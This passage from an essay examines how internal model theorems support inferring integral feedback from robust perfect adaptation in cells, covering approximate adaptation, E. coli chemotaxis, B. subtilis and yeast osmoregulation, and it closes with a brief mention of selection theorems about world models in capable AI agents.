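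We can apply this count to the antithetic controller, with X₂ promoting the production of R and R breaking down at a steady rate. Without R and the two reactions that determine its set point, the network has two species, X₁ and X₂, and three reactions, which are the binding of X₁ to X₂, the production of R and the breakdown of R. Production and breakdown of R cancel each other, so they form one cycle. Nothing is conserved, so the count is 3 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 0. R therefore keeps its resting level if any of those three reactions speeds up or slows down, as long as the network remains stable. Hirono and colleagues prove that every case of adaptation that is independent of the rate laws corresponds to a part of the network with a count of 0.

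### One design, many mechanisms

In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, Xiao and Doyle describe it as well known that robust perfect adaptation and integral feedback control always occur together in a large class of nonlinear systems. Some feedforward circuits also adapt robustly to their input, so a general equivalence of this kind can hold only if "integral feedback" includes feedback that appears after a change of coordinates. Under this broader definition, it is less clear what we learn about a cell from the fact that it uses integral feedback.

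One answer is that we learn why so many details do not matter. *Perfect adaptation in biology* argues that understanding the structural constraints behind adaptation lets biologists look past the details of each implementation. *Design Principles as Minimal Models* develops a similar philosophical account using *minimal models*, which are deliberate caricatures that explain a pattern common to many different systems. In its main example, particles hop between the points of a grid in only six directions. No real fluid behaves this way, but the model accurately reproduces how fluids flow through a pipe because it shares a few essential features with them, such as the conservation of momentum, and the remaining details make no difference to the flow.

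The essay sets four conditions for such an explanation. Many systems must show the behaviour, different mechanisms must produce it, those mechanisms must share some essential features, and the model must have those features in an economical form. The essay argues that integral feedback meets all four, since systems as different as bacterial chemotaxis and thermostat-controlled heating return to a set level. Some philosophers regard design principles like this one as outlines of mechanisms, and others think they provide a separate kind of "design explanation". The essay rejects both views because it holds that integral feedback explains by showing which details are irrelevant.

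The account is convincing for systems that have a physical integrator, but the third condition is a problem if every redescription counts. The shared feature is then that the system's equations can be rewritten as integral feedback. For many systems, the theorems show that this follows from adaptation itself, so the feature would add little beyond the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The essay also defends the claim that integral feedback is necessary by saying that the structure entails the behaviour. That would show the structure is sufficient, but to show it is necessary, the essay would need to argue that the behaviour entails the structure.

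How much detail is irrelevant also depends on the question. Whether the circuit contains x or z doesn't matter for explaining why the output returns after a step in u, but it matters a great deal for designing a drug to stop the adaptation. A drug that blocked the effect of y on the rest of the circuit would freeze z in the feedback circuit, and the output would settle at 0.5 after a unit step. The same drug would do nothing to the feedforward circuit, where y doesn't affect the rest of the circuit.

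## What changes when adaptation is only approximate

The theorems used to infer an integrator from adaptation apply to an error that goes exactly to zero, which no experiment can demonstrate. In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) followed the activity of the bacterium's signalling pathway with two fluorescent proteins. One bleaches faster than the other, so the baseline drifts upwards during a recording. They corrected for the drift by drawing a straight line between readings taken before and after the stimulus. Any mistake in that line was smaller than the scatter between repeated measurements, but when the signal returns to within that scatter of the baseline, the true error may be either zero or merely small.

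Better instruments would narrow this range, but it would always include some nonzero errors. Even for engineered systems, Bin and colleagues describe zero final error as an "often quite idealistic" requirement. A biologist therefore needs to know whether a cell with a small error must contain something close to an integrator.

### Two circuits with the same small error

Suppose that the toy circuit's integrator leaks at a rate g:

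dy/dt = u - z - 2y

dz/dt = y - gz

At rest z = y/g, and putting this into the first equation gives

y = gu/(1 + 2g)

A leak of 0.01 leaves an error of 0.98 per cent of u. An experimenter who can measure the output only to within 2 per cent of u cannot tell a perfect integrator from one with a leak of up to about 0.02.

Now remove z altogether and strengthen the direct pull on the output instead:

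dy/dt = u - Ky

This circuit's resting error is u/K, which is 1 per cent of u when K = 100. If K is 102, the error matches the leaky circuit's for every constant u, because the leaky circuit's resting error, gu/(1 + 2g), equals u/102 when g = 0.01. But the high-gain circuit has no variable that could store a value, whereas z in the leaky circuit would take 69 time units to lose half its value if the error stopped reaching it.

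The two circuits respond differently before they settle. The table shows how each responds to a unit step in the disturbance and then, once it has settled, to the disturbance returning to 0.

| Circuit | Resting error | Highest output after the step | Lowest output after u returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect integrator | 0 | 0.37 | -0.37 |
| Leaky integrator, g = 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.37 | -0.36 |
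| High gain, K = 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

With a single variable, the output climbs straight to its resting value without overshooting. A small resting error is therefore poor evidence for a memory on its own, but much better evidence when it follows a large pulse. *E. coli* could not use the high-gain circuit to find food, because it relies on the pulse to detect that conditions have changed. Delay can also make strong direct feedback unstable. In the circuit with K = 100, the output oscillates with growing amplitude if the feedback is delayed by more than about 0.016 time units, and feedback that works by making new molecules always involves some delay.

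### The approximate internal model theorem

*An approximate internal model principle* (Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias, 2008) extended Sontag's exact theorem to small errors. Its theorem concerns a family of systems whose equations vary smoothly with one small number ε, such as a leak rate. A quantity is *of order ε* if it is at most some fixed multiple of ε when ε is small.

Signal detection has the same definition as in the exact theorem, except that r, the number of differentiations before the input appears, must also be the same for every ε. A system in the family adapts approximately if, for every input in the class, the output and its first r derivatives eventually stay within a bound of order ε. The condition on the derivatives excludes outputs that stay small but oscillate very fast. For example, ε sin(t/ε) stays between -ε and ε, but its rate of change swings between -1 and 1 however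 small ε is.

The theorem shows that any such system contains an *approximate internal model*. After a change of coordinates, one part of the system receives only the output, and while the output is of order ε, this part can generate every input in the class to within an error of order ε. The technical conditions of the exact theorem still apply. The proof treats ε as an extra variable that never changes, which turns the family into one system. It then solves for the input as before, and setting the small output to 0 changes the answer only by order ε.

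In the leaky circuit, g corresponds to ε. At rest u - z = 2y, so after a unit step with g = 0.01 the integrator settles at 0.98, 2 per cent short of the disturbance. It stays there only because the remaining error, y = 0.0098, replaces what leaks away. If y were 0, z would decay. An exact internal model generates the disturbance with no input, but an approximate one may need a small input for as long as the disturbance lasts.

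The theorem also covers the linear feedforward circuit when its two paths nearly cancel, because its hidden integrator, z = x - y, is then slightly leaky too.

The high-gain circuit looks like a counterexample. Its resting error is of order 1/K, and for every K the input appears in the first derivative of the output with coefficient 1. But y is its only variable, so no other part is left to generate the input. It falls outside the theorem because the equations must vary smoothly all the way down to ε = 0. With ε = 1/K the circuit becomes dy/dt = u - y/ε, which has no meaning at ε = 0. Measuring time in units of ε removes the division and gives

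dy/dτ = εu - y

Now the coefficient of u is 0 at ε = 0, so signal detection fails there. Andrews and colleagues do not discuss this case, but excluding it fits the purpose of their detection condition, which is to ensure that the initial response is of the same order of magnitude as the input.

The theorem is hard to apply to a cell because it requires a family of systems. A biologist measures one cell type with one resting error, say 1 per cent, and the theorem gives no numerical bound on how bad the internal model in that cell may be. The leaky and high-gain circuits both have an error of about 1 per cent, so to know which family a cell belongs to, the biologist would already have to know what causes its error.

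Andrews and colleagues suggested one way adaptation in *E. coli* could become approximate. The usual equations assume that the enzyme CheB removes methyl groups from active receptors equally fast whether or not attractant is bound to them, but the two rate constants could differ by ε. Suppose that CheB works 2 per cent faster on bound receptors, using the constants given earlier for Sontag's example. The total receptor concentration B then obeys dB/dt = y - 0.02x₂, where x₂ is the concentration of bound receptors. B is still nearly an integrator, but the activity now settles 0.5 per cent below its ideal level with no attractant and 1 per cent below it when u = 2.

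### Why integrators in cells leak

A perfect chemical integrator needs a molecule whose concentration does not affect its own rate of change. Del Vecchio (2026), in *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming*, points out that this is impossible in growing cells, because growth and division dilute everything inside them, including molecules that never break down. Every integrator that stores its value as a concentration is therefore leaky.

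Antithetic control, in which two proteins bind and inactivate each other, has the same problem. If growth dilutes both proteins at rate γ, their difference obeys

d(X₁ - X₂)/dt = k₁R - k₃ - γ(X₁ - X₂)

The regulated protein R then settles at a level that depends on how large a difference the controller has to maintain. *Nonlinear feedback drives homeostatic plasticity in H2O2 stress response* gives an example from a cell's defence against hydrogen peroxide. In the paper's simplest model, the peroxide inside the cell returns to exactly zero if one ignores the dilution of the antioxidants that destroy it. With dilution included, it settles at a level proportional to the one outside.

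Del Vecchio's remedy, *quasi-integral control*, is to integrate much faster than the cell dilutes. In the toy circuit this means dz/dt = ky - gz with a large k, and the resting error becomes gu/(k + 2g). With a leak of g = 0.1, the error is 8.3 per cent when k = 1 and 0.98 per cent when k = 10. But when k = 10 the output swings below its resting level before it settles, which it doesn't do when k = 1. Making new proteins is too slow for this, so Del Vecchio recommends faster processes such as binding, or enzymes that switch existing proteins on and off.

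Those enzymes have to be saturated, and it is hard to keep them that way. In mammalian cells with engineered controllers, the added DNA became diluted over time, the cells made less of the controller's protein, and the enzymes began to drop out of saturation (*Robust and tunable signal processing in mammalian cells*).

In *Signal integration and integral feedback control with biochemical reaction networks*, Andrews, Kochen and colleagues examined what happens when a cell switches a fixed stock of protein back and forth. With both enzymes saturated, the amount of switched protein integrates the error perfectly until none or all of the stock is switched, and then adaptation fails. When they replaced one saturated reaction with one whose rate is proportional to the amount of protein available, the network still integrated over short times but adapted only partially. With their parameters, tripling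 the input raises the resting output by about 5 per cent, compared with 29 per cent without the feedback. They also found that, over short times, a chain of five such cycles integrates much better than a single cycle, but it still does not adapt perfectly. A component that integrates well in a brief experiment can therefore integrate imperfectly in the cell.

How much harm a leak does depends on what the output is used for. *A coarse-grained bacterial cell model for resource-aware analysis and design* simulated an antithetic controller inside a growing bacterium. The errors from leakage stayed fairly low, and raising the gain of the controller's amplifier lowered them further. *Autonomous Receptor Tuning via Integral Feedback for Adaptive Molecular Communication Receivers* (2026) analyses a designed receiver in which a leak can do much more harm. The receiver reads messages encoded in chemical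 concentrations and uses integral feedback to keep its receptors' sensitivity in the right range. A leak at a thousandth of the turnover rate of the molecule that adjusts the receptors raises the rate of misread signals by only 2 per cent. At a hundredth, misreadings become 2.85 times as common. At a tenth, they become 4,800 times as common, although the receptors' affinity is off by a factor of only 1.4.

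### How precisely *E. coli* adapts

*E. coli* stores its running total in methyl groups on its receptors, and each receptor has only four or five places for them. If we give z a similar ceiling of 1 in the toy circuit, the output still returns to 0 for any disturbance up to 1, but a disturbance of 3 leaves the output at 1. Unlike a small leak, a ceiling can leave an arbitrarily large error.

Neumann and colleagues looked for the effect of this limit in living cells. They attached a yellow fluorescent protein to CheY, which carries the signal to the motors, and a cyan one to CheZ, which binds CheY when it is active. Energy passes between the two fluorescent proteins when CheY and CheZ bind, so the light they emit shows how active the pathway is. The team exposed cells to step increases in eight attractants, waited up to 45 minutes, and measured the *precision* of adaptation, which is 1 if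 the activity recovers fully and lower if it recovers only partly.

For every attractant, adaptation became less precise as the concentration rose. Precision stayed fairly high for aspartate and a related compound, MeAsp, and dropped furthest for serine and cysteine. Cells also took longer to adapt to stronger stimuli and were left with larger errors. The relationship between adaptation time and precision was nearly the same for most attractants, at least when the cells regained half of their activity within 200 seconds. Neumann and colleagues consider aspartate's high precision the exception, although some of the earlier evidence for precise adaptation came from aspartate.

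To test whether the cells were running out of methylation sites, the researchers used a mutant without CheB, whose receptors stay close to their maximum level of modification. At high attractant concentrations, normal cells adapted less precisely over much the same range that shut down the mutant's pathway. But normal cells were already imprecise at concentrations too low to inhibit fully modified receptors. This is probably because methylation slows as free sites become scarce, so adaptation deteriorates before the sites run out.

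Neumann and colleagues then simulated 4,000 cells swimming for 2,000 seconds near a peak of MeAsp. Lowering the precision of adaptation to about 60 per cent hardly changed how fast the population climbed the gradient, because the cells still ran and tumbled and could respond to changes. However, even a modest loss of precision spread the cells more widely around the peak. Below about 60 per cent, the cells swam almost without tumbling and could barely sense the gradient. Whether imprecision harms the bacterium therefore depends on where it lives. Neumann and colleagues think that gathering exactly at the peak may matter little in the gut or in open water, where gradients may not last long.

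They also suggest that imprecision could be useful. Serine and cysteine slowed the bacterium's growth in a minimal medium at concentrations above 0.1 millimolar, roughly where adaptation to them began to fail badly, while the other attractant amino acids did not slow growth. Natural selection might therefore have kept adaptation poor to stop cells from gathering where these amino acids are harmful. This is only a correlation across two amino acids, and a limited number of methylation sites would produce some imprecision whether or not it helped. The simulations are stronger evidence that selection for climbing gradients would tolerate errors far larger than 1 per cent.

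### Evolving circuits that are good enough

Singhania and Tyson (2023), in *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*, asked which circuits survive when selection rewards nearly perfect adaptation. They simulated networks of three proteins, each of which could activate, inhibit or ignore each of the others, which gives 3⁶ = 729 wirings. The networks reproduced with mutations, some of which changed only the strength of a link while others added, removed or reversed one. Each network's success depended on its response when the signal rose from 0 to 1:

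score = peak change in output / (lasting change in output + 0.05)

The output lies between 0 and 1, so no network can score more than 20. Because of the 0.05, very small errors barely lower the score. A network that peaks at 0.9 with a lasting error of 0.01 scores 15, while one that adapts perfectly but peaks at only 0.7 scores 14.

In a first search from 40 starting networks, the 28 best wirings all contained an incoherent feedforward circuit. When Singhania and Tyson evolved the simplest wirings separately, the better feedforward circuit scored an average of 15.3 and the best feedback circuit 9.8. Once a population had a high-scoring feedforward circuit, mutations changed the other links but selection preserved that circuit. Feedback circuits tended to acquire a feedforward path, and in one set of runs more than 99 per cent of the evolved networks had both. The feedback link in these combined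 networks was often strong, so the feedforward path had not replaced it.

Singhania and Tyson's search contained no exact integrators, so it doesn't show that evolution favours feedforward circuits over integrators. In their equations every protein's activity decays towards a target, at a rate of at least 0.1 for the protein that would have to store the error. Self-activation might have offset this decay, but they excluded self-regulation to keep the search manageable, so the feedback circuits competed only as leaky integrators.

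The score also rewards adaptation to one particular step, while the theorems require adaptation to a whole class of disturbances. Their equations allow a circuit that exploits this difference. Each protein's target activity is a steep function of its total input W:

target = 1/(1 + e^(-10W))

Suppose the output's total input is -0.5 before the signal rises, 0.3 while only the activating path has responded, and -0.7 once the inhibiting path has responded too. The target activity is then 0.007, 0.95 and 0.001. The output pulses strongly, then returns to within 0.006 of its old value, although the activating path is 20 per cent weaker than the inhibiting one. It adapts because it is switched off both before and after the pulse, so the two paths don't need to cancel exactly and nothing has to store the size of the disturbance.

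If the protein that receives the signal is already almost fully active, a second rise in the signal produces hardly any pulse. This does not lower the circuit's score, because the signal never rises twice. A bacterium that had to follow a gradient through many background concentrations would do badly with such a circuit, so selection in a varied environment would be more likely to favour one that works like an integrator.

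## How well living cells bear the theorems out

Experiments can test whether real cells satisfy the theorems' premises and whether biologists can find the predicted component, but they cannot refute the theorems. If biologists found a cell that adapted perfectly without an internal model, they would conclude that it violated one of the premises, perhaps because its output did not react to sudden changes or its variables did not stay bounded.

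Evidence for an integrator comes in three grades. *Behavioural evidence*, the weakest, shows that the cell responds to steps, ramps and other inputs as a circuit with an integrator would. It doesn't locate the integrator, and a feedforward circuit can respond in the same way. *Molecular evidence* identifies a physical quantity whose rate of change depends on the output, using chemistry that doesn't assume the theorem. *Interventional evidence*, the strongest, shows that when biologists alter that quantity, adaptation fails in the way the integrator's equation predicts. How it fails matters because a poison would also stop a cell adapting. In the toy circuit, for example, freezing z at 0 before a unit step should leave the output at exactly 0.5.

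### *E. coli*: a mechanism that biologists already knew

Biologists knew which part of the *E. coli* cell was responsible for adaptation before anyone applied control theory to it. An enzyme attached to the receptors, CheA, activates the protein CheY, which makes the motors reverse and the cell tumble. Attractant inhibits CheA, so the cell tumbles less. The enzyme CheR then adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again, while CheB removes methyl groups. When Barkai and Leibler built their model, biochemical data already indicated that changes in methylation compensate for the attractant, but it was unclear why they compensate so exactly.

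Barkai and Leibler's answer was that CheR always works at its maximum rate and that CheB acts only on active receptors. In the simplest version of their mechanism, the amount of methylated receptor, M, then obeys

dM/dt = V_R - V_B A/(K + A)

where A is the receptors' activity, V_R and V_B are the maximum rates of CheR and CheB, and K is a constant. The attractant concentration does not appear in this equation, so M can come to rest at only one level of activity, whatever the concentration. The rate of change is not strictly proportional to the error, but it is zero only when the error is zero, and M always changes in the direction that reduces the error.

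The equation also predicts what happens when the cell makes more of an enzyme. Suppose V_R is a quarter of V_B, so that the activity settles at K/3. If the cell doubles its CheR, V_R doubles too, and the activity settles at K, three times as high. With either amount of CheR, the activity still returns to its earlier value after a step in attractant. A cell with the wrong amount of CheR should therefore tumble at an unusual rate but still adapt.

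Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this by systematically changing the concentrations of the chemotaxis proteins in living cells. The cells' resting behaviour and adaptation times varied strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not. A network that relied on finely tuned protein levels should have lost its precision. Barkai and Leibler could also point to an older observation that genetically identical bacteria differ in their resting tumbling rates and adaptation times, yet all adapt. The two vary together from cell to cell, as the model predicts if the cells differ in how much CheR they contain.

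The experiment is strong evidence against fine tuning but weaker evidence for an integrator, because a nonlinear feedforward circuit can also keep adapting to its input after its parameters change, with only its resting level shifted. In *E. coli*, this behaviour and the known chemistry of methylation together favour integral feedback.

When Yi and colleagues recognised integral control in Barkai and Leibler's model in 2000 and argued that it was necessary, biologists already had the molecule, a proposed mechanism and an experimental test of its robustness. The theory explained why that mechanism worked so well and suggested that any alternative would also need integral control. Biologists had found methylation without the theory, so the best-known case of correctly inferring an integrator from adaptation was an explanation after the fact.

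The interventional evidence comes from deleting genes. Without CheR, the first term of the equation vanishes, so M should fall to its minimum and the cell should stop tumbling. Without CheB, M should rise to its maximum and the cell should tumble all the time. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Rao, Kirby and Arkin, 2004) reports that both happen and that cells without either enzyme do not adapt. But any theory in which methylation raises activity makes the same predictions. The deletions show that methylation is part of the mechanism, but not that its rate depends on activity alone, the property that makes it an integrator.

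### Ramps and slow waves

An integrator that removes the error after a step should leave an error during a ramp. Shimizu, Tu and Berg (2010), in *A modular gradient-sensing network for chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, measured this error with fluorescent proteins that indicate CheA's activity. They exposed cells to an attractant whose concentration rose or fell exponentially. Because the receptors respond to the logarithm of the concentration, an exponential rise increases their input at a steady rate. To hold its activity constant, the cell must add methyl groups at a steady rate. If that rate depends only on activity, the activity has to stay below its resting level while the concentration rises.

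At rest, CheA's activity was about a third of its maximum. During a ramp it settled at a new constant level, lower when the attractant was increasing and higher when it was decreasing. For slow ramps the shift was about -30r, where r is the fractional rate of increase in concentration per second. If the concentration rises by 0.1 per cent per second, which doubles it in about 12 minutes, the activity drops from about 0.33 to 0.30. Two integrators in series would have brought it back to 0.33.

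In 1983, Block and co-workers inferred the cell's response from the switching of its motors. They found no response to ramps rising slower than about 0.005 per second or falling slower than about 0.01 per second. A single integrator has no such threshold, and Shimizu and colleagues found none when they later measured CheA's activity instead of motor switching.

Shimizu and colleagues also varied the concentration in slow waves. The toy circuit's response to a slow wave is nearly proportional to the wave's frequency, so its output tracks how fast the disturbance is changing. A bacterium swimming through a gradient needs this information. The team found that *E. coli* computes this rate of change for waves below 0.006 cycles per second at 22 °C and below 0.018 at 32 °C (periods longer than about 170 and 55 seconds), but methylation is too slow to keep up with faster waves.

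From the ramp data, Shimizu and colleagues reconstructed how the rate of methylation depends on activity. Near the resting level the feedback is weak: if activity is too high by 0.1, each receptor loses only about one methyl group every 1,000 seconds. They pointed out that they had learned this without monitoring any molecule in the adaptation machinery. That makes the experiment efficient, but it also means the ramps alone provide only behavioural evidence, since a circuit with a hidden integrator could give the same offsets. The link to methylation came from separate measurements on mutants that could not adapt, whose receptors were fixed at different levels of modification. These measurements showed how much attractant each level of modification can compensate for.

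### What the enzymes have to do

Inferring an integrator from adaptation also depends on how closely the real enzymes follow Barkai and Leibler's rule. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, simulated a cluster of 19 receptor pairs that switch on and off together, with eight methylation sites per pair and 152 in total. In the model, an enzyme bound to one receptor can also act on its neighbours, as experiments indicate. The simulated cluster adapted precisely over four orders of magnitude of attractant concentration.

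When Hansen and colleagues allowed each enzyme to modify only the receptor that held it, adaptation became less precise. CheB would then often bind to a receptor that had no methyl groups left to remove, so the rate at which it removed them no longer depended only on the cluster's activity. This is much less likely when each enzyme can reach several receptors. The memory is therefore a total over many receptors, and how accurately it integrates depends on how the receptors share the enzymes.

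The model can also fail in a way that bears directly on Sontag's theorem. In one version of the cluster, very high concentrations of attractant fill all the receptors' binding sites. Further increases then change neither the activity, which stays precisely at its adapted level, nor the number of methyl groups. The cluster no longer detects the attractant, so its methylation no longer reflects the concentration, but an experimenter who recorded only the resting activity would conclude that the cluster still adapts perfectly. Because the theorem requires signal detection, it doesn't support the inference that the cell stores the level of the disturbance at these concentrations.

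Mello and Tu, in *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, examined a fuller model with 65 molecular states that included the activation of CheA, CheB and CheY. They derived six conditions for perfect adaptation. One is that attractant binds to the receptors much faster than the enzymes modify them, which experiments confirm. Another is that the rates at which CheR and CheB bind to a receptor vary linearly with the receptor's activity. The last condition is harder to accept because it holds strictly only if the free amounts of the two enzymes, each divided by its binding constant, are equal. Nothing in the network's structure guarantees that equality, so it requires the kind of tuning that Barkai and Leibler's mechanism was supposed to avoid.

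Mello and Tu found that their model could break some of these conditions and still adapt almost perfectly, partly because some proteins are far more abundant, and some reactions far faster, than others. They concluded that the robustness of real cells depends on this nearly perfect adaptation, which holds over a much wider range of parameter values than perfect adaptation does. *E. coli* therefore seems to satisfy the exact theorem's premises only approximately, even before it runs short of methylation sites.

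More recent experiments mostly assume methylation's role. In January 2026, *Spontaneous switching in a protein signalling array reveals near-critical cooperativity* reported measurements of individual arrays, each made of thousands of receptor, enzyme and scaffold molecules, in living *E. coli* cells. The paper treats the receptors' chemical modification as the array's negative feedback signal and investigates how strongly the array's molecules act together. Such work adds detail about the component that reads the memory, but it does not test the necessity theorem.

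### *Bacillus subtilis*: the same memory stored differently

If function fixed the chemistry as well as the control strategy, distant relatives that behave alike should have similar circuits. *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, probably separated from *E. coli* more than a billion years ago. It also runs, tumbles and adapts, and it shares five chemotaxis proteins with *E. coli*. Some of these are so similar that CheR and CheB from either species work in the other. Yet Rao and colleagues list striking differences in what happens when biologists delete the corresponding genes:

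| Missing protein | *E. coli* | *B. subtilis* |
|---|---|---|
| CheY | Only runs | Only tumbles |
| CheW, which links receptors to CheA | Only runs | No visible change |
| CheR | Only runs | Runs and tumbles, but adapts imprecisely |
| CheB | Only tumbles | Runs and tumbles, but adapts imprecisely |
| All proteins that regulate methylation | Does not adapt | Adapts partially or oscillates |

Several effects in the chemotaxis pathway are reversed between *E. coli* and *B. subtilis*. Attractant inhibits CheA in *E. coli* but stimulates it in *B. subtilis*, and activated CheY makes *E. coli* tumble but *B. subtilis* run. These two reversals cancel, so attractant makes both bacteria run for longer.

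Rao and colleagues proposed a model in which the two species also store the attractant level differently. *E. coli* uses the total number of methyl groups. In *B. subtilis*, a methyl group at position 630 of the receptor raises activity, while one at position 637 lowers it, and the cell adapts by shifting methyl groups from one position to the other. The difference between the two amounts is then the integrator, much as the difference between two proteins is in antithetic control. A biologist who measured only the total would get the same value before a step in attractant and after adaptation, and might wrongly conclude that methylation doesn't store the attractant level.

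Rao and colleagues describe this as "same software, different machine code". The theorems would lead us to expect two quite different circuits to share one control strategy, whereas a biologist who had relied on the similarity of the genes would have predicted the wrong wiring. But the comparison between the circuits is weaker evidence for the theorems than it seems, because Rao and colleagues used the theory to build the model. They held that robust adaptation requires integral feedback and chose the model's reactions with robustness in mind, so the simulated *B. subtilis* was bound to contain an integrator.

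The independent evidence is mixed. Changing the receptor so that position 630 can't carry a methyl group lowers CheA's activity, and the same change at position 637 raises it, as the model requires. However, Rao and colleagues inferred many of the other interactions from mutants, without direct experimental confirmation. The model also predicts that the total number of methyl groups stays constant throughout adaptation, but in experiments it falls quickly after a step and then slowly recovers. Rao and colleagues could not find a version of the model that reproduced this and still adapted robustly.

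The last row of the table also shows that methylation is not the only route to adaptation. Rao and colleagues attribute the partial adaptation to two additional feedback loops, through CheY and another protein, CheV. In a simulation, feedback through CheY could produce precise adaptation without methylation, but only with well-chosen parameters. They speculate that early bacteria relied on such a circuit and later acquired methylation, which made adaptation robust. The stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* adapts precisely without methylation, through a process that involves three versions of CheV. A species like this would test the theorem better than *E. coli* did, because a biologist could predict that it has some kind of store before knowing which molecules provide it.

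### Yeast under osmotic stress

In baker's yeast, biologists made the inference before they had identified the molecule. A yeast cell keeps its contents more concentrated than its surroundings, so water presses outwards against the cell wall. Adding salt outside the cell lowers this pressure, and the cell shrinks. A signalling protein called Hog1 then moves into the nucleus, and the cell accumulates glycerol until the pressure is restored.

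In *A systems-level analysis of perfect adaptation in yeast osmoregulation* (2009), Muzzey, Gómez-Uribe and colleagues tracked cell volume and the amount of Hog1 in the nucleus while they changed the salt concentration. After a step increase in salt, cell volume reached its minimum within 20 seconds and nuclear Hog1 peaked within about 90 seconds. Nuclear Hog1 then returned to its original level across a range of salt concentrations, taking about 25 minutes in one set of recordings. Cells that made much less of the enzyme that activates Hog1 responded more weakly but still adapted perfectly, so adaptation did not depend on a finely tuned level of that enzyme.

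Muzzey and colleagues took it as established that such a system must contain integral feedback, and asked where it was. They divided the network into four parts: the signalling from the membrane to Hog1, the processes that Hog1 controls, the processes that work without Hog1, and glycerol accumulation. Each part might or might not contain an integrator, which gives 16 possibilities. They then used experiments to narrow these down.

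The area under the Hog1 pulse grew in proportion to the size of the salt step, as it would in the toy circuit, even though the pulse's height levelled off. This was one piece of evidence for a single integrator somewhere between Hog1 and glycerol.

They also replaced Hog1 with a version that a drug could switch off. With the drug present, Hog1 still entered the nucleus after a salt step, but it stayed there, and the cells did not recover their volume. Cells with normal Hog1 adapted despite the drug. This intervention reveals more about the network than salt steps could. In a feedforward circuit, blocking the output's effect on the rest of the cell would leave adaptation intact, so the loss of adaptation is good evidence of physical feedback through Hog1.

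Finally, they raised the salt concentration steadily for nearly 45 minutes, to 0.75 molar. Neither volume nor Hog1 returned to its original level during the ramp, but both did soon after the salt stopped rising. Hog1 had not completely settled when the ramp ended, so the experiment does not strictly rule out a second integrator in series. Muzzey and colleagues calculated that, even on a pessimistic extrapolation, Hog1 would have needed more than two hours to adapt, by which time the salt would have exceeded 2 molar and almost certainly killed the cells.

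They concluded by elimination that the integrator is a process that depends on Hog1 and acts before glycerol synthesis, though it might consist of several parallel reactions.

The hardest alternative to exclude is that glycerol accumulation is the integrator. Muzzey and colleagues rejected it because glycerol should then have kept building up in the drug-treated cells for as long as any Hog1-independent process contributed to it. For the build-up to stop, all those processes would have had to switch off within about 20 minutes, which the researchers considered extremely improbable. But one process they measured did behave like that, since the drug-treated cells temporarily leaked less glycerol after the salt step. Another of their results supports their conclusion. After normal cells had adapted, Hog1 was back at its original level, yet the cells were still making and leaking more glycerol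 than before. If glycerol were the only store, production should have fallen back along with Hog1, so something that affects production seems to retain the memory.

When Muzzey and colleagues wrote, nobody had identified the molecular mechanism behind the integrator. They tested one candidate, a chain of reactions that supplies material for glycerol, by removing a gene whose loss cuts the activity of the chain's main enzyme by nearly 95 per cent. Cells without the gene adapted as well as normal cells and almost as quickly. The yeast experiments therefore provide strong behavioural evidence for an integrator and interventional evidence for the loop around it, but no molecular evidence for the integrator itself. The method also assumes that the integrator lies within one of the four parts, whereas the theorem allows it to be a combination of variables from several.

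The theory still helped Muzzey and colleagues identify which experiments would distinguish the possibilities, and it gave them reason to focus the search on saturated reactions that depend on Hog1. *A systems biology analysis of long and short-term memories*, which concerns osmotic adaptation in fungi, describes a feedforward loop that could also adapt perfectly. In that loop, the stress signal activates a response protein directly and also makes the cell produce a second protein that deactivates the first. The loop cannot account for Hog1's rapid adaptation, which does not require gene expression, but it could operate elsewhere in the cell's response.

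### The choice of cases

Biologists chose these examples partly because the cells adapt so well. Singhania and Tyson suspect that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in nature and that nearly perfect adaptation is often good enough. Choosing examples this way would badly distort an estimate of how many cellular systems contain integrators. It is less of a problem for the necessity theorems, which apply only to systems that adapt and so must be tested on such systems, chosen without regard to how they adapt.

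*E. coli* is not typical even of bacteria. *Design principles of a bacterial signalling network* (2005) compared several possible network designs and found that *E. coli* has the smallest one robust enough for almost every cell in a population to respond accurately. *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) reports that most bacteria have several versions of the *E. coli* proteins and more complicated pathways. The memory that *E. coli* stores in one kind of methyl group might be spread across several pathways in other species, which would make it much harder to identify.

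Engineered cells avoid the uncertainty about what the circuit contains. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic robust perfect adaptation achieved by negative feedback coupling*, combined negative feedback with weak, linear positive feedback. In principle, positive feedback can help by offsetting a leak. If the toy circuit's integrator leaks at a rate of 0.1 and stimulates itself at a rate of 0.09, the net leak is 0.01 and the resting error falls from 8.3 to 0.98 per cent of the disturbance. A successful circuit of this kind shows that a design is sufficient for adaptation, but it can't show that evolution had no other option, because the engineers chose the design.

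Natural systems that adapt for some reason other than integral control are the most likely to expose the theorems' limits. One candidate is the feedforward model of sensory adaptation in eukaryotic cells, which Iglesias described, and yeast may provide another. *Perfect adaptation achieved by transport limitations governs the inorganic phosphate response* describes yeast genes that help the cell collect phosphate when it is scarce. At intermediate phosphate concentrations, the system is in a robust, perfectly adapted state, which the paper attributes to limits on transport into the cell.

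A transport limit could produce this behaviour without an integrator. If the proteins that import phosphate are working at full capacity, extra phosphate outside the cell does not increase the amount coming in. The genes' activity then stays the same because the change never reaches them, and nothing in the cell has to store the outside concentration. Sontag's theorem would not apply, since the output would not react to the input. A biologist who compared only the resting levels at different phosphate concentrations could easily mistake this for integral feedback, so it is worth checking that a change in phosphate moves the output away from its resting level before looking for a mechanism that brings it back.

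## Theorems that infer a world model from an AI agent's competence

In the biological cases, the ability to return to a set level pointed to a component that stores one quantity. AI researchers would like a selection theorem that proves more, namely that an agent that succeeds at many tasks must have an internal model it could use to plan. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes this style of argument from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth and notes that classical results do not prove this. They show that an agent can act optimally by consulting a model of its surroundings, but not that it has to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent does not need such a model, because it can keep looking at the world instead of storing a description of it.

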